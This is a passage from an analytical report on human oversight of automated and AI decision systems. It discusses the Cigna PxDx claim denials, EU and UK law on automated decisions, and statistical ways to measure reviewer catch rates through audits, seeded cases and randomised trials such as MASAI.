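A reviewer has authority when she can stop or change an outcome without having to fear the consequences. A policy document alone cannot give her this. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they enter everyday practice, which depends more on shared habits and informal talk than on regulations. If a reviewer has seen a colleague criticised for slowing payments, she may accept doubtful recommendations even when the policy allows her to reject them.

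Penda's use of individual scores shows how hard it is to get clinicians to pay attention to alerts without also pushing them to obey every one. By the end of the 2025 study, the lowest-scoring tenth of clinicians left no visits in red. They may have fixed every real problem, or kept editing until the alert disappeared. In the later trial, experts judged about 4% of the advice in red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate, and a clinician aiming for a perfect score would have followed that advice too. Managers could instead review a sample of the alerts that clinicians rejected and give credit for rejecting bad ones.

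It is easier to check whether reviewers have enough time. Dividing their working hours by the number of decisions they sign gives the most time they can have spent on each one, on average. For the insurer, this is six minutes.

### Cigna's claim denials

An investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), described PxDx, a program used by the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on a bill was one for which Cigna would pay for the test or procedure. If it was not, a Cigna doctor could sign the refusal without opening the patient's file.

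Company records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 30,000 hours if each request had taken six minutes. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple code-matching program that involves no AI and speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests. It also said that the program pays most of the claims it checks, that it does not deny anyone care because it runs only after treatment, and that patients can appeal.

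Part of this reply is reasonable. If a claim lacks the right code, a doctor may have nothing medical to weigh, and a longer look would waste her time. But then her signature only adds the appearance of a medical judgement. If the file contains a good reason for an unusual test, she cannot find it in 1.2 seconds. A patient whose claim is refused after treatment may have to pay the bill. Appeals would correct few mistakes, since Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

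In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argued that their insurance plans promised a medical director would make the decision, but that a program had made it instead. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna's review was inadequate.

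PxDx may not be AI, but an organisation can use a language model in the same way. A named person with formal authority signs each decision, and her workload is so heavy that she almost never changes one.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

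These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so a model that handles car insurance claims probably falls outside it.

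Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not a system counts as high-risk. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

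Adding a token reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan.

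This rule may require reviews that an escalation threshold would not select. Suppose the invented insurer operates in the EU and its model refuses 500 of the 10,000 claims a day. Many of those refusals will have a low estimated risk of error, so no reviewer will see them, although each may affect the customer significantly. Reviewing all 500 would exceed the team's capacity of 480 checks. If the insurer can rely on the contract exception, it must review only the refusals that customers contest. If customers contested one refusal in ten, the team would have 50 to check each day, about a tenth of its capacity.

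The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics) produced the decision. The Act permits more solely automated decisions than the EU does, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People still have the right to an explanation of a significant decision, to human intervention and to contest it.

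None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate. A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on each refusal would struggle to meet any of the tests. A reviewer who spends three minutes and agrees with the model 99% of the time is harder to classify, because a high agreement rate proves little by itself. A court would need records of how she handled the cases the model got wrong.

### Green's objection

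In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that such policies can do harm. He finds two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, for reasons given in the previous section. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should reject. If critics say that a risk score is inaccurate or unfair, officials can answer that a person makes the final decision.

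Oversight can also let the agency and the supplier blame the reviewer when a decision goes wrong, even though they chose the algorithm, her workload and the information on her screen. Responsibility fell in a similar way outside government, after the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She deserved some of the blame, but Uber had chosen to rely on her alone.

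A defender of oversight can accept all of this and still object that removing the reviewer would leave the flawed algorithm in place with nobody to stop it. Some reviewers help, as the hotline workers and the better judges did. Oversight also need not serve as an excuse if the law regulates the algorithm too. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test accuracy and keep records, and having a reviewer does not exempt them from these duties.

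Green would still allow human review, but he wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that there is evidence the planned oversight works. He also wants the public to have a say in the decision. He and the defenders therefore disagree mainly about who has to prove what. Article 14 requires a supplier to make effective oversight possible, but it does not expressly require anyone to measure whether reviewers catch the system's errors. Green would require that evidence before the system is used.

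## What operating records show and what they hide

Managers usually judge a running system by a few figures from its logs. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. The log figures don't measure that directly, because the logs don't show what would have happened without the reviewers.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
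|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | How much work the system sends to reviewers | Whether it sends the right cases |
| Time per review | That some reviews were too short to be real | Whether the longer ones were careful |
| Override rate | How often reviewers disagree with the model | Who was right |
| Backlog | Whether reviewers keep up with arrivals | Whether they keep up by hurrying |
| Late-found errors | A minimum number of errors that got through | How many nobody has found |
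| Total human hours | What the arrangement costs in labour | Whether the work prevented any harm |

The escalation rate depends on more than the model's accuracy. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a test for companies to run before deploying an AI agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites one of its results, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. But to reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. One possible reason is that the second system's errors were easier to identify in advance.

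Late-found errors are the closest of the six to a measure of harm, but the count depends on who looks for them. Suppose the 116 daily errors among the insurer's unreviewed claims are 40 wrong refusals and 76 wrong payments. If one in four wrongly refused customers complains and nobody reports a wrong payment, the insurer hears of only ten of the 116 errors. It would hear of even fewer if it made complaining harder. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. It recommends tracking the number of objections, how often they succeed, and how accessible the process is.

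*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes measures for AI companies that use AI in their own research, recommends reporting how severe each defect was and how long it took to find. The time matters because defects in recent work have had less time to be found, which makes that work look better than older work. An insurer comparing September's claims with March's can correct for this by counting only errors found within, say, 30 days of each decision. The paper also notes that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, so a low count after a switch to AI could reflect weaker detection.

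### Why a 3% override rate is ambiguous

In the earlier notation (a for the model's accuracy, k for the catch rate, w for the share of right answers wrongly overridden),

override rate = (1 − a)k + aw

An operator who logs only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. If the insurer's reviewers override 3% of the 480 recommendations they see in a day, any of these situations could be the cause:

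| | Good model, perfect reviewers | Poor model, weak reviewers | Very good model, harmful reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 3% | 20% | 1% |
| Errors caught | 100% | 15% | 50% |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Overrides a day | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Errors left after review | 0 | 82 | 14 |

In the middle column, the remaining errors cost the insurer more than $16,000 a day. In the last column, review increases the number of errors, since the model alone would have made only five.

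An override rate of zero is easier to interpret than a high one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, notes that somebody who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. A high rate can be good or bad. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) describes concern about patient safety as doctors overrode more medication alerts. But *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* checked 382 alerts against patients' records and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so doctors would have been right to override most of them. The study covered 20 drugs chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher among all alerts.

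Many operators have little evidence of how well their systems work besides their reviewers' decisions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate them. If those people miss errors, the systems look better than they are.

### Claims without a verified answer

The insurer has a verified answer only for claims that somebody has checked. For most of the 9,520 claims a day that the model settles alone, the insurer knows only what it paid. Suppose reviewers never miss an error. A manager who estimates the model's error rate from reviewed claims alone gets 20%, but if she also counts every unreviewed claim as correct, she gets 1%. The true rate in this example is 2.1%, and collecting more months of the same data would not bring either estimate closer to it.

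In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out that, in bail decisions, a court learns whether a defendant comes back for the hearing only if the judge released him. If D = 1 marks cases whose outcome becomes known, the records give Pr(error | D = 1), while the operator needs Pr(error). The two differ whenever the cases with known outcomes are riskier or safer than the rest. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that this gap is hard to avoid because the evaluation data come from the decision system that the evaluators hope to improve.

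Adjusting for the recorded facts of each case may not be enough, because people also act on facts that nobody records. Suppose two claims look identical on paper, but a reviewer phones both customers and sends an inspector to look at the car of the one who hesitates. Inspected claims will then be worse than uninspected claims with the same paperwork. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

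Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 70 of another 100, of whom ten miss their court date. An evaluator can then test an algorithm in three steps:

1. Take the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. The court knows what each of them did.
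2. Rank them by the algorithm's risk score and remove the 20 riskiest, which leaves 70.
3. Count how many of these 70 missed their court date, and compare the number with the strict judge's ten.

If the answer is seven, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison is fair only if cases reach the judges roughly at random, so that the two groups of 100 are alike. The comparison can't test a release rate above the lenient judge's 90%. The count also leaves out the ten people the lenient judge detained, so the result is exact only if the algorithm would have detained them too.

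Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out what such differences can reveal in general. Suppose two reviewers at the insurer each receive 100 similar claims at random. The first orders 30 inspections and finds nine false claims, while the second orders ten and finds four. The first reviewer's 20 extra inspections uncovered five extra false claims, so the formula of Chen and colleagues gives

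(9 − 4)/(30 − 10) = 25%

as the share of false claims among all claims of this kind. The formula requires that the reviewers differ in how often they order inspections, that chance decides who gets which claim, and that a reviewer affects what the insurer learns only by ordering an inspection or not. It also requires that a reviewer's extra inspections don't concentrate on claims that are worse in ways nobody recorded. Inspectors exist to look at suspicious claims, so this last condition will usually fail, and 25% is probably too high.

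Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong and also derive bounds. In the example, the first reviewer found 9% of claims false and confirmed 21% honest, so between 9% and 79% are false. This range requires few assumptions but is of little use to a manager.

Another approach is to fill in the missing answers wherever experts consistently make the same decision, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested its version of this approach in simulations based on a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides to investigate. It beat the alternatives in all but one setting, which the paper describes as the method's failure mode. If all the experts make the same mistake, this approach adds that mistake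 to the data as the truth.

None of this helps with claims that no reviewer sees. A fixed threshold treats all claims with the same stated risk alike, so it can't be compared with a more cautious decision-maker. These methods need overlap, the statistical term for every kind of case having some chance of getting a verified answer. A court can create that chance only by releasing people it would otherwise detain, but the insurer can investigate some claims after paying them.

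### Auditing claims that nobody reviewed

A random audit of unreviewed claims has four steps:

1. Draw claims by lottery from those the system did not escalate.
2. Give each to an experienced reviewer without the model's recommendation, and allow enough time to call the garage or the customer.
3. Record the answer as right, wrong or unknown. Counting unknown answers as right would bring the original problem back.
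4. Calculate the range of error rates that fits the result.

If the audit finds no errors in n claims, the upper limit p at 95% confidence is the error rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 claims, p is almost exactly 1%. A convenient shortcut is to divide three by the number of claims.

At 24 audits a day, the insurer in the earlier example needs two and a half weeks to audit 300 unreviewed claims. Since 1.2% of those claims contain an error, it should expect to find three or four errors, and it has only a 2.5% chance of finding none. If it finds four, its best estimate of the error rate is 1.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 3.4%. The errors could therefore be costing from about $7,000 to $64,000 a day. To halve the width of that interval, the insurer would need roughly four times as many audits.

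The calculation assumes that the auditor finds every error. If she finds only 60% of them, a clean audit of 300 claims limits the true rate to 1.7% instead of 1%. The average can also be low even when a small group of claims is very bad, such as those from the dishonest garage. The insurer can audit new garages more heavily to find such groups, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall rate.

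### Seeded cases and airport screening

The insurer can measure the model with an audit and the reviewers with seeded cases, which are old claims with known answers. It changes the names and dates on these claims and puts them in the queue with a recommendation. Some recommendations should be wrong, to measure how often reviewers catch errors, and others right, to measure how often reviewers change correct answers to wrong ones. The system must block any payment on the seeded claims.

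If reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is

0.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100)

or roughly 72% to 88%. This would be enough to rule out the 15% catch rate in the middle column of the override table. It says little about individuals, however. With about 17 seeded errors for each of the six reviewers, someone who caught 80% of hers could have a true rate anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. Detecting a fall in the team's catch rate from 80% to 70% would take about 290 seeded errors before the change and as many after it.

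Airports have used this method for years and call it threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. At many airports, under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before she can return to work.

A hit rate on projected threats is useful only if those threats resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners at a European airport to rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In these images, the added weapon seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem mostly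 affected images of loose items in trays, 65% of which looked unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases.

Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this rate probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. If screeners catch 95% of the unrealistic images, they must catch about 84% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. The gap could be larger for real attackers, because they try to hide what they carry. The raters had also rarely seen a real bomb on an X-ray, so they may have accepted some unrealistic images without recognising the flaws.

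Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the hit rate suitable for comparing screeners, because those who detect more projected images also do better in a separate certification test. An insurer could similarly use seeded claims to see whether reviewers catch fewer errors in the afternoon or after a change to the screen, even if the measured catch rate is higher than the true one.

Choosing seeded cases is also difficult because the insurer's store of known errors contains mostly those that a reviewer once caught, so it leaves out the kinds that reviewers never notice. Adding errors found through random audits and customer complaints would make the test harder and more realistic. The insurer could also occasionally ask reviewers to guess which claims were seeded. If they guess much better than chance, they may be treating test claims differently from real ones.

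### Blind second review

The blind second reviews of a random sample, described in the previous section, can also measure the catch rate on real errors instead of seeded ones. To do this, the insurer should hide both the model's recommendation and the first decision from the second reviewer, and have a third person investigate any difference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) specifically recommends auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the model, to check for rubber-stamping.

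Suppose the sample contains 250 claims from the insurer's queue. The first reviewers caught 40 of the model's errors, the second reviewers independently found 35, and 28 errors are on both lists. The first reviewers therefore caught 28 of the 35 errors that the second reviewers found, or 80%. If that rate holds for all errors, there were 40/0.8 = 50 in total. The two groups together found 47, so both missed about three.

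This estimate assumes that the two groups miss different errors. If a skilfully forged invoice fools both groups, the true catch rate is lower and more than three errors escaped. The second reviews also take nearly 38 hours, at nine minutes a claim.

With a catch rate from seeded cases or second review, the insurer can interpret its override rate:

model's error rate = override rate × share of overrides that are right / catch rate

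Suppose reviewers override the model on 3% of the claims they see, and every override is right. The model is then wrong on just under 4% of those claims if reviewers catch 80% of its errors, and on 20% if they catch only 15%.

### When corrections become training data

Developers often treat the reviewer's final decision as the right answer when they train or test the next model. This can count the old model's mistakes as correct. In the example of the poor model with weak reviewers, the model is wrong on 96 of 480 claims and reviewers correct 14 of them. The other 82 wrong answers stay in the data and match the old model's output, so the old model appears to be 97% accurate when its real accuracy is 80%. A new model that got every claim right would score only 83%, because it would disagree with the data on those 82 claims, and a developer who relied on this test would keep the old model.

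Automation bias can cause this even with careful reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends getting an independent judgement before revealing the machine's, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests logging the share of decisions that have such a judgement.

The heart sound experiment showed that the first answer can be the better label even when asking for it does not improve the decision. Developers can collect first answers for a random sample of claims and reserve them for testing new models.

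Reviewed claims are also harder than ordinary ones. Over twelve and a half working days, the insurer's reviewers check 6,000 escalated claims, of which about 1,200 contain an error. Suppose 300 random audits of the other 119,000 claims find four more errors. Pooling the two sets gives an error rate of 19%, about nine times the rate across all claims, so a model trained on the pool would overstate the risk of ordinary claims.

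Sampling weights correct this by counting each claim as many times as the number of claims it represents. An escalated claim counts once, because the insurer checked all of them. An audited claim counts 119,000/300, or about 397 times. The weighted error rate is

(1,200 + 4 × 397)/125,000 = 2.2%

which is close to the true 2.1%. Riz à Porta and colleagues made the same kind of correction. They had deliberately filled a quarter of their sample with threats that screeners had missed, although screeners miss only about one in ten, and adjusted the ratings so that these images did not count for too much.

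Large weights also magnify the effects of chance and mistakes. One more error in the audit would raise the insurer's estimate from 2.2% to 2.5%, and one wrong label on an audited claim would affect training as much as 397 wrong labels on escalated ones, so the insurer should review the audited claims most carefully. Weights also cannot represent a group that had no chance of selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only when every kind of case has a real chance of getting a label and whether a label is missing depends only on the recorded data. A random audit meets both conditions by design if the auditor can reach a decision on every claim she draws.

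An insurer may not discover that a claim was false until months after paying it. Suppose 100 false claims get through each month, and the insurer discovers 30 of them within a month, 60 within three months and 90 within six. If developers retrain the model after one month and count every undiscovered claim as honest, they mislabel 70 false claims. If they wait six months, they mislabel only ten, but the model learns nothing about tricks that fraudsters have started using since then. The separate fast queue that Lykouris and Weng propose shortens the wait for a reviewer, but it doesn't expose a garage's fraud any sooner if the reviewer can't recognise it. The insurer could train mainly on claims that are at least six months old and use recent audits to check whether the model still works on new ones.

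## Trials of people and machines working together

The insurer can learn from audits and seeded cases how often its model and its reviewers are wrong, but not what would happen if it removed the reviewers or hid the model's recommendation from them. To find that out, it has to compare how people alone, the machine alone, and the two together perform.

Suppose that people who decide claims without the model take nine minutes over each one and get 3% of them wrong. If the insurer's six reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see and spoil no right recommendations, a day's 10,000 claims turn out like this:

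| | People alone | Machine alone | Machine with six reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left | 300 | 212 | 135 |
| Human hours | 1,500 | 0 | 48 |
| Claims that wait for a person | 10,000 | 0 | 480 |
| Cost of errors and labour | $120,000 | $42,400 | $28,920 |

A trial without a machine-only arm would show that the reviewers and the model together remove 165 errors a day, but not that the model accounts for 88 of these and the reviewers for only 77. The trial also has to record staff hours and customers' waiting times, because the arrangement with the fewest errors may cost more than it saves or keep customers waiting too long.

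### Shadow mode

Shadow mode, in which the staff can't see the model's answers, costs little and puts no customer at risk. It shows how often the model and the staff disagree and, once the true answers are known, which was right more often.

Results on live cases can differ from results on test cases. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of AI for reading mammograms. In reader studies, which use test cases, the AI scored 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when researchers compared the AI with the original readings of mammograms from women who had attended screening, the two did about equally well.

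Shadow mode can't show what people would do with the model's answer. It also suffers from selective labels, because the insurer may never learn whether a refusal was right.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. The researchers also learned more about the cases that only the AI had flagged, because the conference reviewed them. The study can't show how the AI's marks would have influenced the two radiologists, since they read without them.

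### Showing advice in a random half of cases

In a trial, researchers can show the machine's advice in randomly chosen cases and hide it in the rest. A person still makes every decision, so organisations can use this design where the law doesn't let a machine decide.

From 2017 to 2019, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* and say that, to their knowledge, this was the first real-world randomised trial of its kind. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can leave on a signed promise to return or must deposit money as bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the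 scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores and recommendation for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The recommendation existed even when nobody at the hearing saw it, so the researchers could measure how often the judge agreed with it without seeing it. Decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge didn't. A court that recorded only the first figure would greatly overestimate the influence of the advice.

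Selective labels make it harder to tell whether the advice improved decisions, because the court's records show wrong releases but not needless bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this with the help of the random assignment, as the counts for missed court dates show:

| | Scores hidden (943 cases) | Scores shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise, missed a court date | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
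| Released on a promise, missed none | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |

Chance made the two groups alike, so about the same share of each would have come back if released on a promise. When the judge saw the scores, the share of people rightly released was 0.6 percentage points lower, so the share who needlessly had to post bail must have been 0.6 points higher. In general,

change in wrong decisions = change in wrong releases − change in right releases

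The rate of wrong decisions was 0.8 points higher (0.2 + 0.6) with the scores than without them. The uncertainty is about seven points in either direction, so the scores could still have had a moderate benefit or done moderate harm. The fuller analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

No algorithm decided cases alone in this trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues used its data to calculate the best and worst results one could have had. They could not calculate an exact result because nobody knows how people would have behaved if released in cases where the judge set bail but the algorithm would not have. Even in the best case, following the algorithm's recommendation every time would have led to more needless bail than the judge's own decisions. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model they asked to decide each case from the same facts.

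Which arrangement is better also depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge over the algorithm if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crimes, they favour the judge if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a crime. Below these thresholds, the data are inconclusive.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that the scores changed decisions modestly. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released on a promise to return to court when the scores were available, compared with 58% when they were not. Among all people in the trial, 28% committed a new crime when the scores were available and 27% when they were not. That difference was not significant, and neither were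 the differences in days in jail, missed court dates and measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations: the scores did a poor job of separating risky people from safe ones, and bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released on a promise but not if released on bail. If so, even perfect advice could have improved the outcome only for that group.

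### Habits that cross from one group to the other

Randomising cases can mislead because the same people handle cases with and without the machine's help. A judge who sees the scores in half of the hearings may learn which facts raise them and apply that knowledge in the other half. The two groups would then look alike even if the advice had changed every decision. A reviewer who gets used to the machine's help may instead do worse without it, which would make the machine look more useful than it is.

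Imai and colleagues tested whether the judge's decisions depended on how many cases had come with scores on the previous hearing day. They found no sign of this, but in their simulations the test reliably detected only an effect large enough to multiply the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. Because the test compares each day with the one before, it would also miss a slow change in the judge's habits that affected both groups equally.

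An organisation can avoid most of this by randomising reviewers, as Penda did with its clinicians, so that each works in only one way. The trial then includes whatever people learn from the tool over weeks of use, although they may still pass this on to colleagues in the other group.

The price is a much larger trial. Decisions by one reviewer tend to resemble each other, because some reviewers are stricter or more careful than others. Statisticians measure this with the intracluster correlation, written ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. If each reviewer handles m cases, the trial needs

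1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many cases as it would if every case were independent. With 50 cases per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45.

Suppose the insurer wants to test a new screen that might raise its reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 90%. One in five recommendations in its queue is wrong, so the share of claims with an error after review would fall from 4% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, the trial needs about 1,140 independent claims in each group. The clustering described above raises this to about 3,930 claims, or 79 reviewers, in each group.

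Giving each reviewer more claims helps only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.05, one reviewer's claims never provide more information than 1/0.05 = 20 independent claims, so each group needs at least 57 reviewers, and the insurer has six in total. Even if the three with the new screen all did better than the other three, that result would occur by chance one time in twenty. Randomising claims rather than reviewers would suit this insurer better, since each reviewer would contribute to both groups and her strictness would largely cancel out.

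### Randomising or staggering sites

Some tools affect even the staff who don't have them. If two reviewers share a queue, the one without the tool benefits when her colleague works faster, so a trial has to compare entire offices. Such a trial measures the effect of making the tool available, including to staff who ignore it. Managers often need to know this, but low use of the tool can hide a benefit to the people who do receive it, as may have happened with the AI stethoscope.

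Clustering increases the required sample more here because sites are large. The practices in the stethoscope trial had about 7,600 patients each. At that size, a within-practice correlation of only 0.001 would multiply the required sample by more than eight.

In a staggered trial, every site gets the tool eventually, in random order. Managers may find this easier to accept because no site goes without. The analysis must compare sites that have switched with sites that haven't, within the same month, which is impossible once the last site has switched. If errors fall from 6% in winter to 4% in summer at every site, a before-and-after comparison at a site that switches in spring will make a useless tool appear to cut errors by two percentage points. Staggering also fails if the supplier updates the model halfway through, because later sites then receive a different tool.

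### The MASAI mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested an escalation rule in Sweden's national screening programme. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

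In the other group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read every examination, and a second radiologist also read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the software's findings as they read.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates in this table, and the other figures come from Gommers and colleagues:

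| | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would increase the rate of interval cancers by less than 20% compared with standard reading. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of the interval is just below 1.20, so the trial met its aim.

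The headline that AI cuts interval cancers by 12% overstates the result. The confidence interval includes an 18% rise, and the two rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 women with interval cancers. A trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming a 12% fall.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% with AI. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the other 1.2 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.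 The women's next screening rounds should help show whether it is right, since earlier detection ought to leave fewer cancers to find.

AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. Standard screening needs two readings per woman, so this cut leaves about 1.1 readings, which would mean roughly one examination in ten had a second reader. Total reading time might fall by less than 44% if the AI's marks slowed each reading, but a reader study that ESR Essentials cites suggests they don't, since reading times of about 150 seconds differed by only three seconds with and without AI.

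MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. No group was read by AI alone or by a single radiologist without AI, so the trial can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. Removing a second reader shouldn't by itself reveal more cancers, so the information from the software probably explains the higher detection rate. But the trial tested the risk score and the marks on the image together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

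The result may not hold at other sites. The radiologists had moderate to high experience, and the researchers didn't record race or ethnicity, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. All the mammography machines came from one manufacturer (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Many national programmes, including Germany's, require two readers, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains, but where one radiologist already reads alone, AI can't save work by replacing a second reading.

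The European panel also cites two studies without random assignment in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. These results make a benefit elsewhere more plausible, although differences between the groups of women could account for part of the increases.

### Few systems have had a field trial

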